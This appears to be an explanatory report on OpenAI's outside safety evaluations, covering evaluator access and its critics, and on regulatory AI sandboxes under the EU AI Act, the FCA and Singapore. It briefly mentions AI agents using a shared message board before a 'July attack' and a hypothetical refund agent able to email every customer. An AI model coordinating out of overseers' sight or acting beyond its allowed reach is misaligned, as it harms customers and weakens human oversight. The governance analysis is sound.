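This is more than a company usually shows outsiders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models among what the evaluators may see. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

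The evaluators still have less access than employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It adds that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

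Interviews matter because an evaluator who sees only the documents she asked for may never learn what to ask about. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal team had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the July attack. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

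Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has too much say over what the evaluators examine and whom they meet. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed in October. thezvi identifies a larger gap, which is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The agreements can produce useful research about models but don't yet amount to an audit of the company.

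### What a legal sandbox permits

Governments can supervise tests through regulatory sandboxes, like Britain's scheme for financial firms. The EU AI Act gives the most detailed rules.

*Article 57* of the EU AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with others. A company testing a system there agrees on a plan with the national authority, which can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that can't be reduced. A company that follows the plan in good faith is protected from administrative fines under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage to other people. After the test, the company receives a report that it can use as evidence when it seeks approval for the product.

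Article 58 covers admission and terms, including safeguards for tests on real people. Article 59 lets companies reuse personal data for certain projects in the public interest. For these projects, the law does require technical containment. Companies must keep the data in a separate, protected environment and can't use the results to make decisions about the people concerned.

Article 60 covers real-world tests of high-risk systems outside a sandbox. The company submits a plan to the authority. If the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law provides otherwise. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once by up to six more. The company is liable for damage and must be able to recall the system quickly. Article 61 requires that consent be dated and documented, and that participants receive a copy.

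Reversing a decision at a participant's request, as the Act requires, may not undo its consequences. An employer can withdraw an automated rejection, but the job may have gone to someone else by then.

Another EU law, the Digital Omnibus, changed the timetable in July 2026. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than planned. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. A company may therefore find no national sandbox to join in December 2026, and protection from fines is of little use where the duties haven't started.

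Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began AI Live Testing in 2025 for firms ready to use AI in real financial markets. Monzo, NatWest and Santander were in the first group. The regulator helps firms work out how to test and monitor their systems, but the firms remain responsible for obeying its rules. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, also from 2025, matches companies that use AI with specialist testers. It covers agents and risks such as leaked data. Singapore has no general AI law to exempt participants from, so the main benefit to them is the testing.

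None of these schemes is enough to contain an agent. A legal sandbox changes what the authorities may do to the company, but it doesn't close a network connection, remove a credential or stop a payment. If the refund agent could email every customer before the shop joined, it still can afterwards, unless the plan requires a limit and someone builds it.

### Do regulatory sandboxes work?

Most of the evidence comes from finance and is mainly about business success. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied firms in the FCA's original scheme. In the two years after they entered, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that hadn't, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. The researchers think that entry reassured investors and made regulation less costly to deal with. The comparison can't completely remove the effect of selection, because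 the regulator chose the firms it considered promising.

The FCA also reported in 2017 that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round continued towards a wider launch. That could mean the products were good, or that the tests seldom stopped a bad one. Neither figure shows whether customers suffered less harm. AI sandboxes are too new to have comparable results.

Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, accuse the financial sandbox of "riskwashing", or making products look safer than they are. They worry that a regulator's involvement reassures people even when nobody has shown that the risk is smaller. The criticism is weaker for schemes that relax no rules, such as AI Live Testing, but customers may still mistake participation for the regulator's approval.

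A regulator could admit companies to the sandbox only if they agree to report safety evidence. Before the refund agent's trial, the shop would agree to report every wrong refund, every misdirected email and every time staff had to step in. The regulator could then compare those numbers with the errors human staff make on similar requests, and publish the results of both failed and successful trials.
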